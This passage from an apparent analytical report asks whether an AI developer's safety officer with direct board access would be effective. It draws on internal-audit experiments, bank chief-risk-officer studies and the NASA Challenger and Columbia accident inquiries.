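The experiment is good evidence that the audience affected the ratings. The evidence about why is weaker because it rests on the auditors' own reports of feeling threatened. The result also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since some auditors may exaggerate risks to a manager who can easily deal with them. A lower rating still conveys some warning, so an attentive committee might still have acted on it. Norman and colleagues also tested breaking the assessment into separate parts, which didn't bring the expected benefits, so a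 more detailed form may not make a nervous officer more candid.

A later experiment found something similar in one of its two measures. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, gave 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The auditors rated the risks and then made a recommendation. Unexpectedly, they recommended the investment more favourably to the committee than to management, even though management wanted it.

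The risk ratings followed a different pattern. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where future managers spend a few years before promotion. When the case described such a company, auditors who reported to senior management gave ratings closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the committee did. Otherwise, the reporting line made no significant difference. Reporting to the board may therefore protect people who hope for a job in management but do little for those who don't.

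Other experiments give more support to direct reporting. In a doctoral experiment from 2012, auditors rated control risk (the risk that a company's checks will fail) higher when their head of department reported mainly to the chair of the audit committee. The difference for fraud risk was only marginal. Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, asked auditors whether a weakness in a company's controls was serious enough to count as "material". When the fault lay in a specific process, auditors were somewhat less likely to call it material if management, rather than the audit committee, had the main influence over their department.

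Gramling and Schneider also described a fault in the "tone at the top", the example that a company's leaders set. Auditors were less likely to call this fault material than they were with the faulty process, and the researchers warn that auditors under an audit committee may under-report problems when the committee itself is the weakness. A safety officer could likewise find it harder to tell directors that the risk threshold they approved last year is reckless than to tell them that a product team ran a poor test.

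In *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, Chacko (2020) tested experienced auditors in the United States and India. Chacko expected career auditors who reported to the chair of the audit committee to be more cautious than those who reported to the chief financial officer, but found no significant evidence that they were. Any effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

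Rodgers and Al Fayi (2019), in *Ethical pathways of internal audit reporting lines*, describe earlier research on reporting lines as inconsistent. They suggest that Norman and colleagues might have found something different with less experienced auditors. This objection matters little for safety officers, because a developer would presumably appoint somebody experienced. The experiments' conflicting results are a bigger problem. The studies used different cases, managers and measures of candour, and the effect of a reporting line could easily depend on all three. Their results are not a good reason to expect that moving an officer's reporting line to the board will, by itself, make the officer much more candid.

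### Careers, power and the duty to report

An officer's hopes of promotion may matter more than the reporting line. Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, asked internal auditors how likely an auditor would be to tell a superior about a fraud worth either 1% or 30% of the company's net income. They thought reporting was less likely when the company was preparing auditors for management, and the size of the fraud made no difference.

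The auditors in Eller's experiment felt a strong duty to report the fraud whether or not they were in line for promotion. Eller concludes that they knew they should report it but had an incentive not to. One result fits this explanation poorly, because auditors in line for promotion did not expect reporting a large fraud to harm them personally any more than other auditors did. They did feel less urgency about reporting. A safety officer hoping for promotion might likewise delay a warning until after the launch, which would be as bad as burying it.

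Giving the board control over careers does not clearly help. Rose, Rose and Norman, in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised* (2013), tested whether 74 internal auditors would resist management's aggressive accounting, and varied how much power the board had over promotions into senior management. According to a later summary by Hoos and colleagues, auditors who expected such promotions were less objective, and more power for the audit committee reduced objectivity further. Koonce (2013), in *Discussion of 'Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised'*, questioned whether the experiment captured how companies really work and whether an experiment was the right method. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an officer who depends on the board is independent, since the officer still has to please the board, which may also want the launch.

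In one experiment, internal auditors also did not demand larger accounting corrections when the audit committee had more financial expertise, even though they believed such a committee had more power over management. Norman, Rose and Suh (2011), in *The Effects of Disclosure Type and Audit Committee Expertise*, studied 73 heads of internal audit and their deputies, who had nearly 14 years of audit experience on average. Each read a case about an error in a company's lease accounting and chose how large a correction to demand. In every version of the case, management could appoint and dismiss audit staff with the committee's approval.

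They did demand smaller corrections when the error was in a footnote than when it was on the balance sheet. Appendices to safety reports could get similar treatment. An officer might fight hard over the main conclusion that a model is safe to release, but accept a misleading description of the hacking tests in an appendix. A board that reads only the conclusion would not learn about the disagreement.

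Having the same person do the work and check it may be a bigger obstacle to reporting problems than a distant board. Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009), in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, found that auditors' involvement in managing risk affected their willingness to report a breakdown in risk procedures to the audit committee. A strong relationship with the committee made no apparent difference. The three lines model is meant to prevent this conflict of roles, which closer contact with directors is unlikely to resolve.

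A safety officer can also unintentionally lead their staff to filter what they report. In *The Importance of the Chief Audit Executive's Communication*, Hoos, Kochetova-Kozloski and d'Arcy (2015) varied whether internal auditors received a message from their head of department emphasising cost cutting or effective controls, and found that this could sway the auditors' judgements. If a safety officer tells the team that another delay would cost the company too much, they may find fewer reasons for one, and the officer can then truthfully report that the team found nothing.

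Research on whistleblowing suggests that incentives and a sense of duty both encourage reporting. In an experiment by Xu and Ziegenfuss, reviewed by Eller, 185 internal auditors were more likely to report fraud when the company offered cash rewards or long-term employment contracts. This is roughly the remedy in Tirole's model. A long contract seems better for a safety officer, since a cash reward for each warning would encourage false alarms. Eller also reviews a survey of 653 directors of internal auditing by Miceli and colleagues, in which auditors were less likely to report wrongdoing when they did not feel that their job or their conscience required it. Writing the duty to warn the board into the officer's job description may therefore help in itself, although people who feel a strong duty may also differ in other ways.

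All these experiments share the weakness that nobody's job was at stake. Gramling and Schneider acknowledge that their participants faced no loss of pay or employment, had less information than real auditors would, and judged a single invented company. Without real consequences, people probably look braver than they are, especially in studies that ask whether they would report a fraud. But a hypothetical accounting case also removes reasons to speak up. A real safety officer, for example, may believe that people will die if the model is released.

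A one-off case also leaves out the relationship between an officer and a board. Directors who have met an officer privately every month for three years, and have thanked the officer for bad news, may seem much less threatening than an audit committee described in a written case. The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how many warnings a safety officer would withhold.

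### Pressure on real auditors

Surveys can cover people whose jobs really are at stake. For research published in 2015, Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. They also interviewed heads of audit around the world and ran focus groups, according to the Wisconsin School of Business article *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*, in Accounting Today, reports that 54.7% of the heads of audit surveyed had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding. Executives had told 49.0% to stay out of high-risk areas, and 31.5% to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else.

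The pressure on auditors ranged from threats of dismissal, and even violence, to cuts in staff and budgets. An order to stay out of a high-risk area is worse than an order to change a finding, because the auditor never gets a finding at all. Similarly, a manager might tell a safety officer that the team has no computing power to spare for rerunning the hacking tests. The officer could tell the board about the refusal but not about any flaw the tests would have found.

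Boards apply pressure too. The finance magazine CFO reported that, among heads of audit who had felt pressure to change or suppress findings, 87% named one or more of the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the top operations officer as a source, and 18% named the board or audit committee. Auditors deal with executives far more often than with directors, so the gap doesn't show that a typical director is less threatening than a typical executive. Still, the fear of the audit committee in the experiment by Norman and colleagues had some basis in real companies.

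Among more junior auditors who had felt pressure, 44% of staff and 34% of managers and directors said in the survey that it came mainly from within the audit department. A warning can therefore be lost before it reaches the officer who has access to the board. A safety officer's staff may need a way to record disagreement. Anthropic, for example, sends employees' comments to the board along with the report.

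These figures need some caution, because an auditor whose finding is in dispute is a poor judge of whether the executive who wants it changed is corrupt or has noticed that it is wrong. People with a grievance may also be keener to answer a survey about pressure, and this is a problem even in very large surveys. The IIA's *Ethics and Pressure* draws on 14,518 auditors in 166 countries, but the organisers recruited them through email lists, websites and social media, so they were not a random sample. Respondents may also be more willing to admit that somebody pressed them than that they gave in, and "at least once" may refer to a single incident in a long career.

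Still, the figures would have to be wildly wrong for such pressure to be rare. The IIA had recommended for years that heads of audit report to the audit committee on their findings and to the chief executive on administrative matters, so many of those surveyed probably already had access to directors when executives pressured them. A chief executive who controls a safety officer's budget and staff could apply the same pressure, even if the officer has the same access to the board.

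## Statistical studies of risk officers and internal auditors

Banks offer the best chance to measure whether a risk officer makes a company safer, because they publish detailed accounts, their share prices provide a daily measure of trouble, and most large American banks appointed a chief risk officer (CRO) between the mid-1990s and 2008. The results are mixed. Banks whose officers had high rank and whose boards paid attention suffered smaller extreme losses, and a handful whose officer reported to the board did better in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. But banks with a CRO also used more risky derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), and banks that had to appoint one by law became no safer.

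### Reporting lines in the financial crisis

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the study most directly relevant to board access, but it includes very few banks. It compares American banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 according to how they organised risk management in 2006. The sample had 372 banks, but only 85 of the larger ones disclosed enough to show whom the chief risk officer reported to. At seven of the 85 the officer reported directly to the board, and at six to the chief executive. The other 72 fell into neither group. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

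After adjusting for each bank's size, capital, loans and board, the researchers found that shares in the seven banks with board reporting returned about 24 percentage points more over the 18 months than shares in the 72. Shares in the six banks with chief executive reporting returned about 28 points less than shares in the 72. These differences are very large, given that shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average. Profits showed the same pattern.

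Thirteen banks are too few to support a strong conclusion, however. If one of the seven had returned 50 points less, the group's average would have dropped by 7 points. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points for the 24-point advantage, and that range assumes that nothing else set the seven banks apart. Their boards may have been more cautious, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to rule this out. The result did hold when they controlled for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis, a rough guide to its long-standing appetite for risk.

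Their other results cast doubt on whether any formal arrangement is enough. Whether the officer sat on the bank's executive board made no detectable difference to returns. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a committee had to meet about seven times a year to be better than none, but committees met only four times a year on average.

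Banks with more independent directors, or more directors from finance, also tended to do worse, although not in every version of the analysis. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholders' wealth before the crisis, which meant taking risks that later went wrong. A board like that would hear from a risk officer who reported to it directly, but might not support them. Aebi and colleagues also warn that a strong risk officer may cost a bank some profit in normal years, so shareholders could be slow to see the value of having one.

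### Rank, pay and an attentive board

A larger study measured the officer's standing instead of the reporting line. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 listed American banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, for each year from 1994 to 2009. Their index has six components:

- whether the bank has a CRO or an equivalent
- whether that person is an executive officer
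- whether they are among the bank's five highest-paid executives
- how their pay, leaving out shares and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee that oversees risk has experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average one

The six components don't include whom the officer reports to. A statistical procedure combines them into one score, giving more weight to those that tend to rise and fall together.

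The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. The average across the sample was 4.7%. Banks with higher scores one year had lower tail risk the next. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score, roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with tail risk 5% to 13% lower, depending on the method. Shareholders would lose about 4.1% to 4.4% on a bad day instead of 4.7%. The benefit is modest, but it appears over 16 years of data, not just in one crisis.

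Ellul and Yerramilli considered selection effects carefully. Cautious banks may build stronger risk departments, but so may banks that plan to take big risks and want someone to manage them. The second kind of selection would make risk officers look less effective than they are.

To find out which was more common, the researchers looked at what banks did after the Russian debt crisis of 1998. If banks matched their risk departments to their risks, those with the worst losses should have strengthened their departments the most, but their scores stayed lower than other banks' for the next decade and rose no faster. This fits the first explanation, in which a bank's culture shapes both its risks and its risk officer, so a simple comparison between banks probably overstates how much risk officers help.

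The researchers then compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the influence of any culture that stays constant. Tail risk still fell when a bank's score rose. But this comparison doesn't account for changes in culture. After a scare, a new chief executive might cut risky trading and promote the risk officer in the same month, and the fall in risk would be wrongly attributed to the officer.

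The remedy for this is an "instrument", something that changes the strength of a bank's risk department but can't affect the bank's risk in any other way. Ellul and Yerramilli used the changes that other banks of similar size made to their risk departments between 1998 and 2000. One bank's decisions shouldn't affect what its peers do, so any link between the peers' changes and the bank's later losses should come from changes in its own risk department. The estimates again showed less tail risk at banks with stronger departments.

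This instrument is clever but has two weaknesses. In 1999 Congress loosened the rules that separated ordinary banking from other financial business. If banks of similar size then moved into similar new activities, the peers' changes could be linked to a bank's risk even if its risk officer had no effect. The peers' changes also predicted a bank's own score only moderately well. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing appetites for risk can't explain the whole result, which seems about right.

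They also cite a study by Keys and colleagues, which found that mortgage lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults on the mortgages they issued. This is useful support because a default is closer to an actual mistake than a fall in the share price. However, cautious lenders may both pay their risk managers more and have fewer defaults.

### How appointing an officer can encourage risk

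*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), however, found that banks that hired a chief risk officer (CRO) went on to use more of the risky new derivatives. Many banks appointed CROs around the turn of the century, after regulators tried to rein in risk-taking, but banks' holdings of these complex, untested derivatives then soared. The study covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by the software company Ncontracts.

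Pernell and colleagues' explanation is partly about what the officers wanted. In a talk summarised in UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), Dobbin argued that CROs had been trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken, and so presented themselves as able to keep a bank within the law while making it more money. Sociologists usually find instead that compliance experts exaggerate the demands of the law, because that makes the experts more important.

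In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell explains that the officers came to see the bank's margin for error as not serving shareholders. On this view, a bank that holds less risk than its limits allow is wasting an opportunity. The officers tried to shrink the margin, and they favoured derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the limit. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bankers' working lives, is consistent with this account. According to its summary, CROs saw themselves as business partners, with some aiming to advise on major decisions and others to build risk into the way the bank measured performance.

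The other part of the explanation is what psychologists call "moral licensing", the tendency of people who have just done something responsible to feel freer to do something irresponsible. Pernell and colleagues suggest that organisations do this too, and that once a bank had appointed someone to worry about risk, other managers let down their guard. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, compared the outcome to giving a pyromaniac the job of fire warden. That comparison fits the officers who wanted more risk, but a bank with an excellent risk officer can also get into trouble if other managers stop checking for risks themselves.

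A company can avoid the first problem by choosing an officer with different training and not rewarding them for growth. Licensing is harder to prevent, because it could happen even when the officer is diligent and independent, and a more impressive officer might make it worse.

The evidence for licensing is also weaker. A bank's accounts don't show whether its traders felt relieved of responsibility when they bought derivatives. A bank that planned to expand its derivatives business would also have had good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the appointment may not have caused the purchases. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk departments the following year, as one would expect if the trading led to the hiring. An earlier draft of the licensing study, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), attributed part of the responsibility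 to chief executives and fund managers as well as CROs.

Managers may also have taken more risk because they could now handle it. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* that a bank may discover it has been too cautious and, trusting its new oversight, decide to take more risk. If a risk officer halves the chance that each risky deal ends in disaster, the bank is safer only if it does fewer than twice as many such deals. Every extra deal adds to the danger if the officer has no real power and does not lower that chance.

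### Banks that had to appoint an officer

Most of these problems arise because banks chose whether and when to appoint an officer. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the crisis, took away some of that choice. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee. Later rules required those with at least $50 billion to also have a CRO by January 2015. The officer had to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, which is close to what some people now propose for AI developers.

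Balasubramanyan and colleagues treated the law as a natural experiment on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They measured how much risk changed at banks that had to add an officer or committee, and subtracted the change at banks that already had one. This removes whatever affected both groups alike, such as the end of the crisis or the new stress tests in the same act, so the difference should be the effect of the new officer or committee.

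Of the 23 banks above the $50 billion threshold, 19 already had a CRO, so the test of officers depends on the other four. Share-price volatility fell at nearly all banks after the crisis, but it fell less at those four, by an amount equal to 23% of the typical bank's volatility. This may not mean that the new officers made their banks riskier, because volatility had risen more at the other 19 banks during the crisis and so had further to fall. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

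The test of risk committees was somewhat better, with 14 banks that had to create one and 38 that already had one. It showed no effect on volatility. A comparison between banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, which should have been similar except for the legal requirement, also showed no effect. The researchers couldn't repeat that comparison for CROs because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

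They later extended the data to 2018 and analysed them in 120 ways, using five measures of risk. They report in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) that having the officer or committee was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the analyses and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the 3% is not evidence of lower risk. The 14% is more than chance would produce if the analyses were independent, but they reuse the same few banks, so one oddity in the data could affect many of them.

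This is good evidence that the mandate had no dramatic benefit, at least for committees. It is weak evidence about officers, because a worthwhile improvement could easily go undetected among four banks. Banks that appointed an officer only when the law required it were probably also the least inclined to listen to one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say that they can't draw conclusions about banks that choose such oversight freely. They also couldn't check from public documents whether the new officers reported to the risk committee, as the law required.

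A bank could comply on paper by appointing risk officers and committees without changing how it manages risk. The average bank's annual filing used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but the increase was unrelated to the new officers and committees, according to a summary by Drexel University's business school. Hines and Peters studied financial companies that set up risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues.

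### Why the results differ

These studies seem to contradict each other, but each varied something different about the officer and most used a different measure of risk.

| Study | What differed between banks | Outcome | Banks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aebi and colleagues | Whom the officer reported to | Share returns, 2007–2008 | 7 (board), 6 (chief executive), 72 (neither) | 24 points better with the board, 28 points worse with the chief executive |
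| Ellul and Yerramilli | The officer's rank and pay, and the board committee's experience and activity | Losses on the worst days, 1995–2010 | 72 | Losses 5–13% smaller for each standard deviation |
| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank had an officer | Use of new derivatives, 1995–2010 | 157 | More use |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced the bank to appoint an officer | Mainly share price volatility, 2005–2015 | 4 forced, 19 not | No consistent effect |

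Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO by 2008, partly because they counted chief credit officers and others with similar bank-wide duties. The differences between banks in the later years therefore came from the officer's rank and pay and from the board. Pernell and colleagues compared having an officer with not having one. Both could be right about the same bank, because managers might relax when the officer arrives and then take fewer risks some years later, when the board gives the officer real influence. None of the four studies tests that sequence, but it would explain why merely having an officer looks useless or harmful while having a powerful one looks helpful.

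The outcomes also conflict less than they seem to, because a bank can hold more derivatives and still have fewer terrible days if it uses some of them as insurance. An earlier version of Ellul and Yerramilli's paper, as Aebi and colleagues describe it, linked strong risk departments to less derivatives trading, which would have contradicted Pernell and colleagues more directly. The later version allowed for the very largest banks trading far more than the rest, and found no significant link in the crisis years.

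The studies agree most about the board. Ellul and Yerramilli split their index to compare the importance of the officer's relative pay with that of the quality of the board's oversight. In the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's pay, whereas fewer bad loans, smaller extreme losses and better share returns were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. Aebi and colleagues likewise found that frequent committee meetings made a difference to share returns but the officer's rank did not. The two studies disagree about directors with a background in finance, whom one counts as a strength and the other links to worse returns. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, neither half of the index was significant on its own, so the evidence from the split is weak. It still suggests that an officer and an attentive committee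 work best together, and that a developer may gain little from appointing the officer without changing how its board spends its time.

### Internal auditors and misconduct

Research on internal audit concerns a different kind of harm, misconduct by managers. Ege (2015), in *The Accounting Review*, used confidential data to score the quality of companies' internal audit departments, and found that companies with better departments were less likely to have managers who committed misconduct. The misconduct included accounting fraud, bribery and misleading disclosures, according to Ege's 2013 summary of the doctoral research behind the article. The link remained after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditors, which suggests that internal audit adds something that they don't.

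Misconduct is a useful outcome for judging safety officers because it is a decision that someone inside the company could have challenged, whereas a falling share price may be nobody's fault. But good auditors also uncover more misconduct, which hides part of their success in preventing it. Selection makes the benefit look larger, since honest executives have less to fear from good auditors and are more willing to pay for them. Ege's controls help with this but can't measure honesty. Other researchers also have trouble repeating the work, because companies don't have to disclose how good their internal auditors are.

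*Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a study of Malaysian companies, initially found that higher internal audit quality went with more "abnormal accruals", accounting entries that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain and that may indicate manipulated profits. This result and Ege's may both be correct, since the studies measured different outcomes in different countries, but a high score for audit quality doesn't guarantee honest accounts.

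Ege's measure was also a composite, so the overall result can't show how much of the benefit came from the auditors' independence. Another study, *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, stresses in its subtitle the "joint importance" of independence and competence. Both plausibly matter for safety officers too.

### What carries over to AI developers

The idea that appointing an officer can encourage risk-taking probably carries over best to AI developers, because it depends on how people behave when a colleague has formal responsibility for a problem. A research lead who knows that the safety officer will review the hacking tests may check them less carefully, and each may assume that the other has counted the attempts. The habit of using up every margin for error could also carry over. If a developer's policy allows a release when a model scores below a threshold, an officer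 who wants to be useful to the business may help teams get just under it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also its chief science officer, would be more tempted to do this than someone with no role in research.

The estimated benefits carry over less well to AI developers. Banks lose money often and in public, so a bank's board soon learns whether its risk officer's warnings were sound. A developer might go ten years without a catastrophe even with a terrible safety officer. The studies also mostly measure shareholders' losses. Shareholders suffer first when a bank's bets fail, which gives its directors a selfish reason to listen to the CRO. If criminals use a model to hack a hospital, much of the damage falls on patients who own no shares in the developer. A board that serves its investors therefore has less reason to back a safety officer than a bank's board has to back a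 CRO. OpenAI's agreement with Delaware, under which directors may consider only the mission on safety matters, is one way to strengthen that incentive.

Banks also have government supervisors, who can inspect the books and order changes, so studies of banks could overstate or understate how much a safety officer would help at an AI developer. A CRO can tell a reluctant chief executive that the supervisor will object, and a safety officer without such a supervisor would have less leverage. But supervisors may also catch many of the worst risks themselves, which would leave a bank's CRO with less to add than a safety officer at a lightly supervised AI developer.

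A law that required safety officers at AI developers would be unlikely to show whether they work. The United States had more than 5,000 bank holding companies at the end of 2007, yet researchers had only four to study that had to appoint a CRO because of Dodd-Frank. Far fewer companies train the most capable AI models, and some already have an officer of some kind. Developers could learn more by keeping better records. Before giving an officer new powers, a company could record how far its models usually score below its danger thresholds, how often teams rerun doubtful tests, and how many problems its researchers report without prompting. If the margins shrink and the researchers report less after the change, the board would have an early sign that people had begun to leave safety to the officer.

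## Accident investigations in high-hazard industries

Unlike the bank studies, accident inquiries can show where a particular warning stopped and who stopped it. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, investigators found that NASA's safety staff had played almost no part in the decision to launch. NASA then created a safety office whose head reported to the head of the agency. After the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, investigators found that safety staff now attended the important meetings but said little, and that the programme they checked paid for their work. NASA has changed its safety arrangements twice since then. Its decision in 2024 to bring a Boeing capsule home without its crew is the nearest thing to a documented success.

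NASA has no board of directors, so its history is an inexact test of direct board access. The nearest equivalent is the Administrator, who, like a chief executive, leads the agency and answers for its budget and schedule. Outside directors might be more willing than an Administrator to hear bad news, but would probably understand less of it.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber O-ring seals had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, or Rogers Commission, reported later that year. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the night before the launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, had held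 a teleconference with their manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one either.

NASA's chief engineer, who was in charge of safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25% of their time and the other for 10%, or about a third of a full-time job in total. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of the department that oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety teams reported to the supervisors who were preparing the Shuttles for launch.

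The staff who did this work missed a clear trend. In the Shuttle's first nine flights, NASA found only one problem with the O-rings in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had one. Wiley Bunn, the director of reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had the data and that anyone who had assembled it properly would have seen the problem at once. Nobody had done so, although spotting trends was a standard part of the job.

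People elsewhere in NASA had little chance to spot the trend. Until 1983, Marshall had to report safety problems and trends to the Shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. NASA then dropped most of that requirement at the request of Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, Martin Raines. Raines later said the change was meant to streamline the system, because the old reports weren't productive once the Shuttle was in regular operation. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent Johnson one copy of each monthly problem list, which went to an engineer in flight control.

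Here the filtering began with a safety director, who apparently wasn't trying to hide anything. An officer at an AI developer could do the same by deciding that the weekly list of odd test results is too long to read.

Marshall also didn't tell the programme's managers about a more serious warning, a "launch constraint", although NASA's rules required it to. After an O-ring eroded far more than expected on one flight in 1985, Marshall placed the constraint on the next six flights, which meant that the fault was serious enough to justify not launching.

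Jesse Moore, the senior headquarters official for space flight, heard about some of the erosion and heard that Marshall was dealing with it by testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure. The higher pressure probably made the erosion worse by blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. Marshall had been using it since the problems became frequent. The commissioners concluded that nobody had meant to deceive Moore.

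An outside check also failed. Congress had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The panel studied many subjects, including brakes, tyres and spare parts, but the commissioners found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint in detail.

A safety officer with direct access to the Administrator would probably not have prevented the Challenger accident if nothing else had changed. The officer would have had only a third of one person's time to study the Shuttle, and no list of problems from Marshall. The commissioners believed that a properly working safety programme might have prevented the accident, but such a programme would have needed far more than access to the Administrator.

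### A safety office that reported to the top

The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA establish an Office of Safety, Reliability and Quality Assurance, independent of the programmes it checked and led by an Associate Administrator who would report directly to the Administrator. The Associate Administrator would have direct authority over safety throughout the agency and enough staff to oversee it. NASA created the post and recruited George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to fill it.

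According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA provided the reporting line, but the new Associate Administrator had no direct authority over safety work at NASA's centres, and that work still depended on other programmes for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that NASA still lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". The centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors recommended funding the offices centrally, but NASA never did.

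A senior post costs much less than independent safety work at every centre, and it is easier to announce. An AI developer could make the same choice by giving its safety officer a monthly meeting with the board while still paying the staff who test its models from the product division's budget.

NASA received further warnings after it began in 1996 to move much of the Shuttle's operation, including a good deal of safety work, to a single contractor. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the change that year and found no unacceptable risks. In 1999, after several close calls, a team NASA had set up warned that the safety organisation was not independent enough and that managers were using past success to justify more risk. In 2002 a task force pointed out that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a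 function one of three "keys" needed for a launch, with NASA and the contractor holding the others.

The accident record can't show whether the office made the Shuttle safer. NASA lost one Shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88. The loss rate was lower in the second period, but two losses would be split this way about 35% of the time even if the risk had been the same on all 113 flights. NASA also redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, so any improvement could have come from the redesign instead of the new office.

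### Columbia

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the Shuttle. The damage caused Columbia to break apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Foam had been hitting Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

Engineers suspected during the mission that this strike was different. The Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit to look for damage, but managers in the Shuttle programme refused. The engineers then had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that an organisation with high-risk operations should instead require proof that an operation is safe.

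Much of the warning was also lost as it moved up the hierarchy. Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried e-mails, but none reached the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. The engineers' 40-minute briefing to a lower-level group, which had already been cut, was reduced to a three-minute item for the Mission Management Team. The title of one slide in the briefing suggested that the damage estimates were cautious, but according to its last line, the foam might be 640 times larger than the pieces in the test data. Later analysis put the figure at 400. A senior manager who read the title and skimmed the rest could easily have missed that line.

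Unlike in the 1986 Challenger accident, safety staff were present in 2003 wherever someone could have stopped the loss of Columbia. They sat on the Debris Assessment Team, in the Mission Evaluation Room and on the Mission Management Team, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them "largely silent". NASA had told the Board in its first briefings that any employee could halt an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the Board found that this was not true in practice.

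The Board attributed the silence mainly to a lack of resources and ability independent of the Shuttle programme. Programmes "bought" safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it got, and the experts' jobs depended on the managers they checked. Safety staff also couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they could only approve the engineers' work without really checking it or argue in meetings against people who nearly always had more information. The Board later tested panels like those on the front edge of Columbia's wing to see how well they withstood such a blow. It argued that in a strong safety culture, NASA's own safety experts would have had the authority to run these tests.

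One especially weak point was an official at Johnson who held four safety roles at once, serving the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, this official organised a review of safety concerns for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, and so had to assess their own work independently. The head of safety at headquarters relied on that review for updates before signing the certificate that a Shuttle was ready to fly. Although the head of safety had a direct line to the Administrator and signed off on every launch, some of the most important information came through somebody who also worked for the programme.

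An AI developer could have the same weakness below its safety officer. If a fully independent officer relies on a single test manager who also works for the product team, the officer will give the board the product team's view of the hacking tests.

### Organisations with better records

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organisations that had managed dangerous technology well. Two of them, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, were in the US Navy. Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors on the Navy's ships. The Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding in submarines, two months after it lost the USS Thresher in 1963. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-military body that checks launches for the US Air Force.

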